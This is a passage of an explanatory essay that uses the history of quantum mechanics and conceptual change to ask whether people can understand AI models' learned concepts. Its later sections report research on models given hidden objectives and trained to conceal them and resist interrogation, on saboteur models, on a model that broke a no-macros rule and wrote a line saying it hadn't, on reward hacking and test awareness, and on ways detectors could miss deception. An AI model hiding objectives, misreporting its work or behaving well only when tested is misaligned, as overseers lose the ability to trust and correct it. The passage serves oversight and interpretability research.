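Here $\hbar$ is a tiny constant. For ordinary numbers, the left side would be zero. The right side contains the quantity that had troubled Cardano. Physicists by then used it routinely, so an idea that had once seemed senseless helped to express the next one.

Matrix mechanics gave correct predictions but no picture of the physical processes behind them. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published a version based on waves and showed that the two were equivalent. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) recounts the argument that followed. Schrödinger objected that people could not visualise matrix mechanics, and held that what we can't comprehend in space and time "we cannot understand at all". Heisenberg thought a theory could provide understanding without pictures.

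Waves were easier to work with because physicists had years of practice with them. Suppose a particle is trapped in a narrow box. Its wave has to fit between the walls, like the vibration of a guitar string, so a narrower box allows only shorter waves, and shorter waves mean higher energy. The exact formula is

$$E_n = \frac{n^2 h^2}{8mL^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of half-waves in the box, $h$ is Planck's constant, $m$ is the particle's mass and $L$ is the width of the box. Halving the width quadruples the energy. Someone who knows the picture can predict that the energy will rise without the formula, and can also explain why tiny crystals called quantum dots glow bluer when they are smaller. The picture soon runs out, though. The wave for two particles needs six dimensions, so it isn't a wave in ordinary space.

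Analogies helped even when they were partly false. Physicists named the electron's spin after the rotation of a ball, although a ball that small would have to spin so fast that its surface moved faster than light. Students learn to keep the part of the analogy that works, that the electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and drop the rest. An analogy also helped physicists work out what Schrödinger's wave meant, because the law that electric charge is conserved has the same form as a law about probability in quantum mechanics (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026, *Scientific understanding across disciplines*).

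Paul Dirac's 1930 textbook put both versions of the theory into one notation. In the late 1940s Richard Feynman introduced diagrams in which lines stand for particles and junctions for their interactions. Each diagram represents one term in a long calculation, so a physicist can sketch the possibilities and then write down the mathematics for each. The diagrams work well for keeping track of the terms, though they are easy to mistake for pictures of what the particles do.

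Physicists still disagree about what quantum mechanics means, a century after they developed it. The equations describe a spread-out wave, but a detector clicks in one place. Some physicists think the wave collapses when someone measures it. Others think every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the world. Still others think the wave only describes what an observer should expect. People have used the theory to build lasers and transistors without settling this disagreement.

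### Using a theory without the full calculation

The philosopher Henk de Regt has built an account of understanding around cases like this one, going back to de Regt and Dieks (2003), *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*. As de Regt and colleagues now state it, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they can use an intelligible theory to give a consistent explanation that fits the evidence.

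Intelligibility in this sense depends on people's skills as well as on the theory. Equations that are opaque to one generation can become intelligible to the next through better notation and more practice. Pictures help but aren't required. The test suits mathematical sciences best, and a theory that fails it could still be intelligible in some other way, because passing is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary.

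By de Regt's test, physicists understand quantum mechanics, because they can reason about boxes and quantum dots as easily as an engineer reasons about bridges. Luo (2023), in *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, points out that this seems to clash with Feynman's remark that nobody understands it. Both can be right, because Feynman's remark fits the open question of what the equations imply about the world, while the test concerns what people can do with them.

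*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) applies these ideas to science done with AI. The test also works well for the networks and tables described earlier. Someone who multiplied out GPT-3's weights by hand would get its exact output but still fail the test, because they would need the whole calculation every time. Chess players fail it for the longest endgames, since they can look up the winning move but can't see why it wins. People pass it for the addition network, because anyone who knows the clock method can tell, without doing any sums, that the network would start to give neighbouring answers instead of the right ones if it had only one circle left.

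An explanation can be easy to follow and still be false. A review of de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that "just-so stories" seem able to meet his conditions for understanding. The matrix account of the shuffling networks was also easy to reason with, but later experiments counted against it. De Regt and colleagues describe work by Petri Ylikoski on how the feeling of having understood can be illusory, and de Regt himself gives that feeling no weight as evidence.

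### Learning a vocabulary that won't translate

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, was a physics student in the 1940s when he found that parts of Aristotle's physics read like nonsense. They made sense once he realised that Aristotle's word for "motion" also covered changes such as growth. In 1962 Kuhn called successive theories incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of "planet", which in Ptolemy's astronomy included the sun but not the earth. "Planets orbit the sun" is therefore incoherent in Ptolemy's terms, and adding a new word to his vocabulary wouldn't fix this, because his categories group the same objects differently from the new ones.

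Many readers took Kuhn to mean that nobody could compare such theories or choose between them rationally. He denied this, and in later work he limited the problem to small groups of terms that people have to learn together. He also came to think a historian learns an old theory the way a child learns a language, and ends up understanding both the old theory and the modern one without being able to translate between them.

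Davidson, who doubted that anyone could make sense of an untranslatable conceptual scheme, pointed out that Kuhn described the old theories in modern English. That is a fair point, but Kuhn needed whole paragraphs to convey what Aristotle meant by a single word, while a label for a model's learned feature is only a phrase long. If a model's categories only partly overlap with human ones, as Ptolemy's do with ours, every short label will be wrong for some cases, even though a person could learn the category by working with it.

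### Old intuitions stay

Psychologists study the same kind of shift in individual learners as conceptual change, in which the learner's concepts themselves have to change. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, distinguish it from ordinary learning, which adds facts to concepts a person already has. For example, someone who reads about an unfamiliar animal doesn't need a new idea of what an animal is.

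Susan Carey describes conceptual change as splitting and merging concepts. Young children have to learn to separate weight from density, and to group plants and animals together as living things. Michelene Chi argues that learners have to move a concept from one basic category to another. Many students, for example, think of heat as a substance that flows into things. More facts about this supposed substance won't help them, because they have to learn to think of heat as a process.

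Shtulman and Valcarcel tested whether the old concepts disappear. They gave 65 students 200 statements on ten subjects, from fractions to evolution, and asked them to judge each one true or false as quickly as they could. Intuition and science agree on half the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". Students got about 84% right when intuition and science agreed and about 63% right when they conflicted, and took roughly 0.4 seconds longer on the conflicting statements.

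These students scored 47% on the conflicting statements about evolution and 50% on those about mechanics, no better than guessing, so some of them had probably never learned the science. The delay is better evidence that old intuitions survive, because it remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. The version Shtulman and Valcarcel published in 2012 had 150 students. Bonar reports in *Science Fact or Fiction* that they were slower and less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects. Those who knew more about a subject showed more conflict, perhaps because someone who has never learned the scientific answer has nothing that conflicts with their intuition.

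Decades of experience don't remove the effect. Shtulman and a colleague found it in 48 adults with an average age of 65 and in 104 younger ones. Science professors show it too, though the tests covered many subjects outside their own fields.

Teaching improves people's answers more than their speed. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 students a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, which explained the science and corrected common mistakes. The gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4 in the subject they studied. The delay on counterintuitive statements fell from about 0.14 to 0.10 seconds, but it fell just as much in the subject they hadn't studied, so the speedup came from practice with the task.

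A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters to someone who gets the answer right, but it could matter more to someone who has to make many quick judgments about an unfamiliar concept, since under pressure they may fall back on the familiar one.

### How much a course can teach

Students can also pass exams in a subject without understanding its concepts. Many who can calculate the path of a ball thrown upwards still believe that the force of the throw keeps pushing it after it leaves the hand. The Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test with almost no calculation, includes tempting wrong answers based on such beliefs.

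Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from this test and a predecessor for 62 courses with 6,542 students, who took it before and after their course. Because some classes started with much higher scores than others, he measured the share of the possible improvement that each class achieved:

$$g = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{100 - \text{score before}}$$

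The 14 traditional courses, which relied mainly on lectures, averaged 0.23. The 48 courses in which students discussed problems and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48, and no course of either kind reached 0.7. At these averages, a class that started at 40% would finish at about 54% with lectures and 69% with discussion and feedback.

Hake had asked teachers to send him their results, and he acknowledged that this favours courses that went well. Nobody assigned students to the courses at random, so the teachers who tried new methods may also have been more enthusiastic. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016) later combined published results from about 600 classes and 45,000 students. It confirmed the advantage and found no sign that it depended on class size, type of institution or students' initial knowledge. Selective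 reporting could also affect these data, since teachers may not publish poor results.

Newton's mechanics is more than three centuries old and has many textbooks and trained teachers, but a lecture course closed less than a quarter of the gap. People tested on a model's learned features probably also need repeated practice with feedback.

### How far the precedent extends to AI

History greatly weakens the argument that people can't understand a concept if it looks senseless at first. But we can't use it to estimate what share of such concepts people will learn, because textbooks contain only the ones that students could learn, and ideas that nobody understood left few records.

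People also invented every concept in these examples, so at least one human mind could already use each of them. The inventors could answer letters, draw diagrams and admit to being confused, none of which AlphaZero could do for the grandmasters who studied its moves.

However, atoms weren't designed for human understanding either. Physicists couldn't get concepts from the electron itself, so they invented their own and kept the ones that worked. The best reason to extend the precedent to AI is that researchers could similarly invent concepts to describe what a model does, whether or not the model uses them.

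People have understood counterintuitive science best when there were short rules to find. Quantum mechanics is strange, but its basic rules fit on a page. Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists now knew the laws behind all of chemistry, but that the equations were too complicated to solve. Chemists relied on rougher concepts, such as the bond between two atoms, which are very useful but have exceptions. Understanding a large model that has learned millions of facts and rules of thumb is probably more like understanding chemistry than like understanding a particle in a box, a textbook problem with an exact solution.

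Another difference is that people may have less time to learn a model's concepts. Mathematicians had centuries to get used to imaginary numbers, and atoms behave the same way today as they did when physicists studied them in 1925. AI companies often replace a model within months, so a concept that only one model uses could be obsolete before anyone has written exercises to teach it. Concepts that many models share would be more worth learning, and AI tutors might help people learn them faster. People would still have to keep teaching them. As *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) puts it, "Understanding that is not passed on does not last", and every new class of physics students still has to unlearn the idea that a thrown ball needs something to keep pushing it.

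## What unreadable concepts would mean for learning from models by inspection

The microscope strategy depends on people turning what a model has learned into knowledge they can use themselves. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives the example of Google Translate. Most people use it for translations, but someone following the strategy would look inside the model for what it has learned about languages.

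Learning from models by inspection would be a slow way to use AI even if people could read every concept in a model. According to the post, Olah doubts it can compete with agents, AI systems that act on their own. It might still be workable if the leading developers were far ahead and had time to spare. Unreadable concepts would make it slower still, and how much slower depends on why people can't read them.

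### The alloy nobody can explain

Suppose a company trains a model to design alloys for jet engine blades. Blades made from the best existing alloy last 8,000 hours in tests, and blades made from the model's alloys last 12,000. Researchers find that the model relies mainly on one feature, which is strongly active for good alloys, but nobody can say what it represents. The case is invented, but Goodfire's *Partnering with Radical AI to Advance Materials Science with Interpretability* announces a similar joint project to build models that design materials for a given purpose and to find out how they do it.

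The feature might add up thousands of small effects, such as a little more rhenium helping slightly when the metal cools slowly. Metallurgists could understand each effect but not keep track of them all, so they would need a shorter version. A short version keeps more of the feature when a few effects are much larger than the rest. If there are 3,000 independent effects of equal size, any 30 of them account for 1% of the variation in the feature. If each effect is instead half as large as the one before, the first three account for 98%.

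Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to compress what a 7-billion-parameter model had learned about detecting Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected chemical marks on the DNA to matter most, because earlier work had linked them to the disease. They then built a simple classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length. On 25 people from a separate study, it scored 0.78, while a similar classifier based on the chemical marks scored 0.55. Guessing would score 0.5.

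With so few people, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.95. Fragment length might also reflect how the samples were collected, not the disease. Still, the model led researchers to a hypothesis they would otherwise have given low priority, and anyone can understand its main concept.

The alloy feature might instead track a pattern in how the metal's crystals lock together that no metallurgist has noticed. The company would then need to teach its metallurgists to see the pattern, with photographs, practice and perhaps conversations with the model. This might take months, but afterwards they could use the concept on problems the model had never been given, such as how to weld the alloy. The microscope strategy works best in cases like this. The main obstacle may be a shortage of qualified people. Sharkey and colleagues point out that few scientists combine expertise in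 machine learning, interpretability and their own field.

A third possibility is that metallurgists can describe the feature only roughly, perhaps as "fine, even grains". They could still use this description if they knew how often it was wrong. If it agrees with the feature on 300 recipes chosen at random, they can be 95% confident that it is wrong for fewer than 1% of such recipes. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be only

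$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

But engineers search for the recipes that look best. If they search 100,000 recipes using a description that is wrong for 1% of them, it will be wrong for about 1,000, and the engineers are likely to pick the ones it overrates. They would have to check the description again on the recipes they picked.

If no person could grasp the feature, people would learn nothing from it through the microscope strategy. The company could still make the alloys, or build a device that reads the feature and lights up for a good recipe. But it would be relying on the model's judgement, which the strategy was supposed to replace with people's. The researchers wouldn't know at the start which of these situations they were in, so it would make sense to try compression and teaching first.

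### The diamond in the vault

People might not need to understand a model's concepts if the model could answer questions using human concepts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how developers could train a model to report what it knows when they can't check the answers. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The system picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people.

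Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and trick the camera into showing it still in place. The predictor probably couldn't predict that video correctly without representing the trick somewhere, so people would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

To get an answer, developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the right answers. Two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training: a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and developers can't train on those cases because the developers would mislabel them.

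Whether training favours the direct translator depends partly on how closely the predictor's ontology matches the human one. If the predictor lists what is at each point in the room, the direct translator only has to search the list for a diamond. If it represents the room as atoms or fields, the direct translator needs a long definition of "diamond" in those terms. The human simulator needs only the video and a model of how people interpret it, so it is equally simple whatever ontology the predictor uses. Penalising complicated reporters therefore favours the direct translator when the two ontologies are similar, but can favour the human simulator when they are very different.

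Christiano and colleagues think a clean mismatch like this one is unlikely. They worry more about messy ones, in which people wouldn't recognise the predictor's working parts as abstractions at all.

AI assistants could teach people enough to label harder cases correctly. But Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape. Developers who insisted on explanations could then fall behind those who didn't.

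The same problem arises with the engine blades. If a blade's X-ray looked clean, a human simulator would say the blade was sound, as an inspector would, even if the model had detected a flaw that X-rays miss.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals and gives counterexamples to all the main types. One proposal imagines a thief who puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, faster on each attempt. The direct translator reports the theft every time, but the human simulator suddenly changes its answer once the screen goes up too fast for the camera to record. Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's state has barely changed. But this fails if the predictor stores facts in something like sentences, because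 a small edit such as inserting "not" can greatly change what a sentence means.

### Progress on eliciting knowledge

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on a model's answers can't guarantee honesty. If the graders make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, the highest-scoring model will copy them. Even if the graders make no mistakes during training, the resulting model may still say what they would believe, including in situations where they would be wrong.

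The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it usually does, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the model. It also assumes that people and the model describe the world with the same variables, so the problem exists even without alien abstractions. If the model does have alien abstractions, it is hard to say what an honest answer would be, because the question might refer to something with no counterpart in the model.

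One recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), still relies on feedback. It trains a language model under graders of varying quality, then asks it to answer as it would for an ideal grader. Nobody can supply an ideal grader during training, so the model has to extrapolate, and it might extrapolate to a very careful person who is still fooled by the video.

Capable models seem to report their beliefs well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers what models believe about a case from many different responses. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of responses. However, this method can't detect knowledge that affects none of them.

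Inspecting a model's activations can reveal some knowledge that the model doesn't state. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, using a verbaliser that turns its activations into text. They asked the model to identify a blog author's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. This was ordinary human knowledge, though, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing could score the answers only because they already knew the right ones.

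### Checking without understanding

A company that can't find out why its alloy works can still test it. *The Legibility Problem*, an Asimov Press essay by the computational biologist Matthew Carter, argues that science already has to deal with results it can't fully explain. Chess players trust engines whose moves they can't explain. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works. Carter mainly fears that AI systems will produce so many results in unfamiliar terms that useful discoveries will go unused because no laboratory or regulator can make sense of them. He proposes a "translation layer" of systems designed to explain discoveries to people.

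*AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* reports a newer example from physics. An algorithm called Urania produced designs that beat the best human plans for detecting ripples in space. Mario Krenn, who led the study, said people now have "to understand what the machine has done". But physicists can assess how well a design should perform before they understand why it works.

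This suggests that checking whether a discovery works may be enough to justify using it. Carter writes that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret, but metformin is a counterexample. Doctors needed to know what to prescribe and whether it worked, and they could learn both from trials without knowing the mechanism. Carter points out that metformin came from a long series of human experiments, which an AI discovery might lack. That is a good reason to test AI discoveries thoroughly, but not to wait for an explanation before using them.

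Some results, such as machine-checked proofs, can be checked for every case, but tests of physical objects cover only a sample. If 300 blades pass a test without a failure, up to 1% of such blades could still be faulty. At that rate, an engine with 80 blades would have a 55% chance of containing at least one faulty blade. To show by testing alone that fewer than one blade in a million is faulty, engineers would have to test about 3 million blades without a failure. But an engineer who knows why the alloy is strong can work out what would weaken it and test for that directly.

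People who rely on checking also learn little that they can apply to other problems. And checking doesn't help when the outcome can mislead them, as in the vault.

### Explanations from other AI systems

Verbalisers are an early version of Carter's translation layer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that training a verbaliser tests only whether its description contains enough information to rebuild the activations. If a verbaliser always described the alloy feature as "strong because of its fine grains", that phrase would identify the feature even if grain size had nothing to do with the alloy's strength.

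Training favours true statements to some extent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the effect was too noisy to rely on for any single claim, and they could test it only on claims about the text, not about the model's reasoning.

Longer training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period after the first 100 rounds of training, even though the reconstructions of the activations kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding activations may have displaced details useful to people. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but doing this throughout training made them vague and full of hedges.

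Generating explanations also takes a lot of compute. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging activations over a stretch of text, but this dilutes anything that appears at only one point.

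People who use an AI explainer have to trust one model's account of another. They need less trust if they test the account's predictions. If the account is that fine grains make the alloy strong, the company can make a version with coarser grains and check whether it cracks sooner.

### Training for readable concepts

Developers could instead make a model use readable concepts from the start. Sharkey and colleagues mention the concept-bottleneck model, which first predicts properties that people have named and then computes its answer from them. The alloy model might have to predict grain size and hardness, then calculate a blade's lifetime from those. A looser approach lets the system form its own rules, as long as people can read them. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* describes a system that expresses what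 it has learned as reusable rules, which physicists can apply to new problems. It adds that the method could also work in materials science.

The drawback is that the restricted model can't use anything it can't put in readable terms. Suppose its alloys last 10,000 hours, the unrestricted model's last 12,000, and the best existing alloy lasts 8,000. The company then gets half of the improvement it would have gotten from the unrestricted model. The 2,000-hour difference between the two models is a rough estimate of how much the unreadable concepts contribute, although some of it may arise because the restricted model is harder to train.

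Pressure to be readable can also produce a model that only looks readable, a risk that *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* acknowledges. For example, the number labelled "grain size" might carry other information that helps the model predict a blade's lifetime. The company could test this by measuring the real grain sizes and substituting them for the model's numbers. If the predictions got worse, the model's numbers would be carrying information other than grain size.

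## Whether it is enough to understand the safety-relevant concepts

To decide whether the alloy model is safe, an inspector needs to know whether it would conceal a flaw from her, what it aims at and whom it might harm, but not why its alloys are strong. If people could understand the few concepts that bear on safety, they wouldn't need to understand most of a model's physics and mathematics.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions people would like to ask about any model, such as whether it has an objective it wouldn't admit to and whether it treats users differently once it has guessed something about who they are. Both questions are in ordinary language, so people already have the concepts they need to understand the answers.

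### Why models should have these concepts

People have written about lies, motives and injuries for thousands of years. A language model can't predict the next chapter of a crime novel very well without tracking who is lying to whom, so a model trained on human text very probably has a concept of deception.

The natural latent theorem gives a more general reason, since any learner that explains the same observations as a person must have the information to recover that person's natural concepts. Fraud may come close to being a natural concept, because an auditor can often detect it from either the accounts or the emails alone.

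Human values are a harder case, and Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to differ most from ours there. A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* replies that people's behaviour depends on what they value, so a model that predicts people well needs some representation of their values. The commenter sees little reason to expect the model's own goals to resemble those values. Such a mismatch is bad for safety, but an inspector can still use the model's concept of human welfare to check its plans.

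### The search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a model's objective. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional study. The study described 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. These included higher scores for recipes with chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, even at the user's expense.

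Four teams of people then investigated the model, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that multiple teams succeeded and that some made good use of interpretability tools.

People can take this test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs and tended to get stuck on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to only 42%, although the researchers had used the same model to develop the agents.

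A verbaliser makes the search easier. Earlier agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded only if the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a verbaliser trained without these documents. It could still draw on them indirectly, because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had learned from them. These agents could succeed without searching the model's training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions that attributed the chocolate to "known reward model biases". An autoencoder trained without the documents had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so someone could read the chocolate label correctly and still learn nothing about the objective.

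Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist interrogation. The model then almost never confessed, even when the automated interviewer knew its secret. But one dictionary feature was active when the model exploited several different preferences, such as putting a country's population in brackets, recommending films and writing needless decimal places. The feature was also active on the invented documents, which suggests that all these quirks involved a single concept. But in the original Llama, it was active mainly on technical text, such as chemistry. An auditor who relied on a label written for the original model would probably have skipped the feature.

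*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an easier test, using models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Someone who knew that three of the five models were saboteurs and picked three at random would get the same result one time in ten.

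The researchers planted all these objectives and could describe them in English. The same is true of the planted behaviours in AuditBench, Anthropic's set of 56 models for comparing audit tools. Such tests show how well auditors find objectives that people can describe, but not whether they would find one that has no human description.

### Harm, cheating and test awareness in released models

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment on features for harm in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, and together they kept the model's attention away from the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature raised accuracy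 to 93%.

Other findings concern cheating. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying that it hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbaliser described this line as a way to mislead the task's grader, although the model had written nothing about misleading anyone. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is getting the reward for a task without doing it properly. The company built probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect this signal as the model works.

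A model that recognises it is being tested may behave well only for that reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in one evaluation, and *Balancing rigor and utility* attributes this to the model's awareness that it was being evaluated. Auditors can respond by steering the model's activations away from the direction that represents being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites this case as one where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

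Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation and had the verbaliser describe the activations at each. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they counted the conversation as test-aware. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of conversations counted as test-aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

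With 50 descriptions per conversation, even rare mistakes add up. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, the share of conversations that counted by mistake would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 conversations counted, and both were about designing evaluations. Experiments that changed how test-like the situation seemed provide better evidence. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the count, and steering it away lowered the count. Rewriting eleven evaluations to look more like real requests never raised the count and often lowered it. The readings therefore carry real information about whether a situation seems like a test, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects one.

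### Harm by means that people don't understand

People can sometimes recognize that a model's plan is harmful even when nobody can follow the plan. A beginner who understands none of a chess engine's moves still knows that the engine is playing to win. Similarly, an inspector who finds that a model predicts that its plan will kill someone can stop the plan without understanding any chemistry it relies on.

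This works only if the model represents the harm. Suppose that blades made from a new alloy shed a dust that damages mechanics' lungs. The alloy model learned only to predict how long blades last, so it may have no concept of lungs, and a search for harmful intentions would find nothing. A general model that has learned medicine might predict the danger, but people would still have to get that prediction out of it, as with the diamond in the vault. If the model doesn't predict the harm, people have to test the product, as they would with an alloy designed by a metallurgist.

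Inspection can also reveal a dangerous ability that a model doesn't display. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models after "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who only questioned the models could easily have concluded that it was gone.

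### Whether "deception" in a model is deception

A feature labelled "deception" may have little to do with an intention to mislead. In one test, auditors gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive. They also traced which features had influenced the answer and found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and gave its own result more weight than the tool's.

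The harm experiment raises the same doubt. Haiku scored about 48%, whereas a model that always chose the wrong answer on purpose would score 0%. That looks more like losing track of the right answer than lying to thwart a dangerous user, although the score would be the same if Haiku lied on about half the questions.

Changing a representation can settle some of these doubts. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 received a request for an odd number along with a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the verbaliser's description to turn the reward into a penalty, then used the edit to steer the model, as they had done with the rabbit and the mouse. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so its representation of the reward had been influencing its choice. However, small changes to the prompt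 could also alter the original behaviour.

For some purposes, a model's concept doesn't need to match the human one. A probe that catches cheating is useful even if nobody knows what its signal means. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* doesn't count such a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a black-box classifier, because that use doesn't draw on any human understanding of the model. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons, chosen partly for what they appeared to mean, were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Understanding can still help in unfamiliar situations, because people who know what a signal represents have some idea of where it will fail.

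### Dangers that nobody has listed

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* poses the question "Did our audit catch everything?" An inspector who checks a model for deception and malice and finds neither still can't conclude that the model is safe, because the danger may be something she never thought to look for. This is the argument for accounting for every feature in a model, so that an unknown danger can't go unnoticed.

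Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and researchers had found about 30 million of them. At ten seconds per label, one person would need about 1,400 working years to read the labels for a billion concepts.

A perfect list of features would not be enough either. Suppose a model that advises pharmacists has one feature for patients over 80, one for high doses and one for keeping answers short. Each is harmless on its own, but together they could lead the model to leave out a warning that an older patient needs. So researchers also have to understand the connections between features, and 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs.

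Many apparent connections may also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that even perfectly separated features have to pass information through channels with far fewer dimensions than there are features. This can create strong connections that do nothing useful in practice. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. An inspector can't ignore these connections, because an unusual input might activate both features.

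Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is much more optimistic. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, but now thinks that ordinary design faults and weak tools, not superposition, explain InceptionV1's mixed neurons. He reports that when the design is improved, with the same size and training data, people can easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer, up from almost none. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, listing the parts is much easier than it seemed, but people would still have to work out what the parts do together.

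Open-ended tools can find some unlisted problems without a complete account. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbaliser showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Nobody would have thought to list this mistake about the user as a danger. But a verbaliser can report only what it can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe it, even when other tools can detect it.

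The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the risk without anyone having to interpret the model's features. For example, a model might do something catastrophic only when a random six-digit number matches a secret code. Testers would need about a million tries, on average, to see this happen. A program that could recognise the comparison inside the model could calculate the one-in-a-million chance without ever seeing the failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect such structure as it forms during training, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that estimate. This could catch dangers that work through alien abstractions. However, it is still a research plan, and somebody would have to define "catastrophic" precisely enough for a program to use.

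### Concepts that change as models improve

A detector that works on one model may fail on its successor. A weak model might mislead people only by saying false things, so its deception feature would track false statements. A more capable model might learn to pick true statements that lead people to a false conclusion. A detector built on the weak model's feature could miss this kind of deception.

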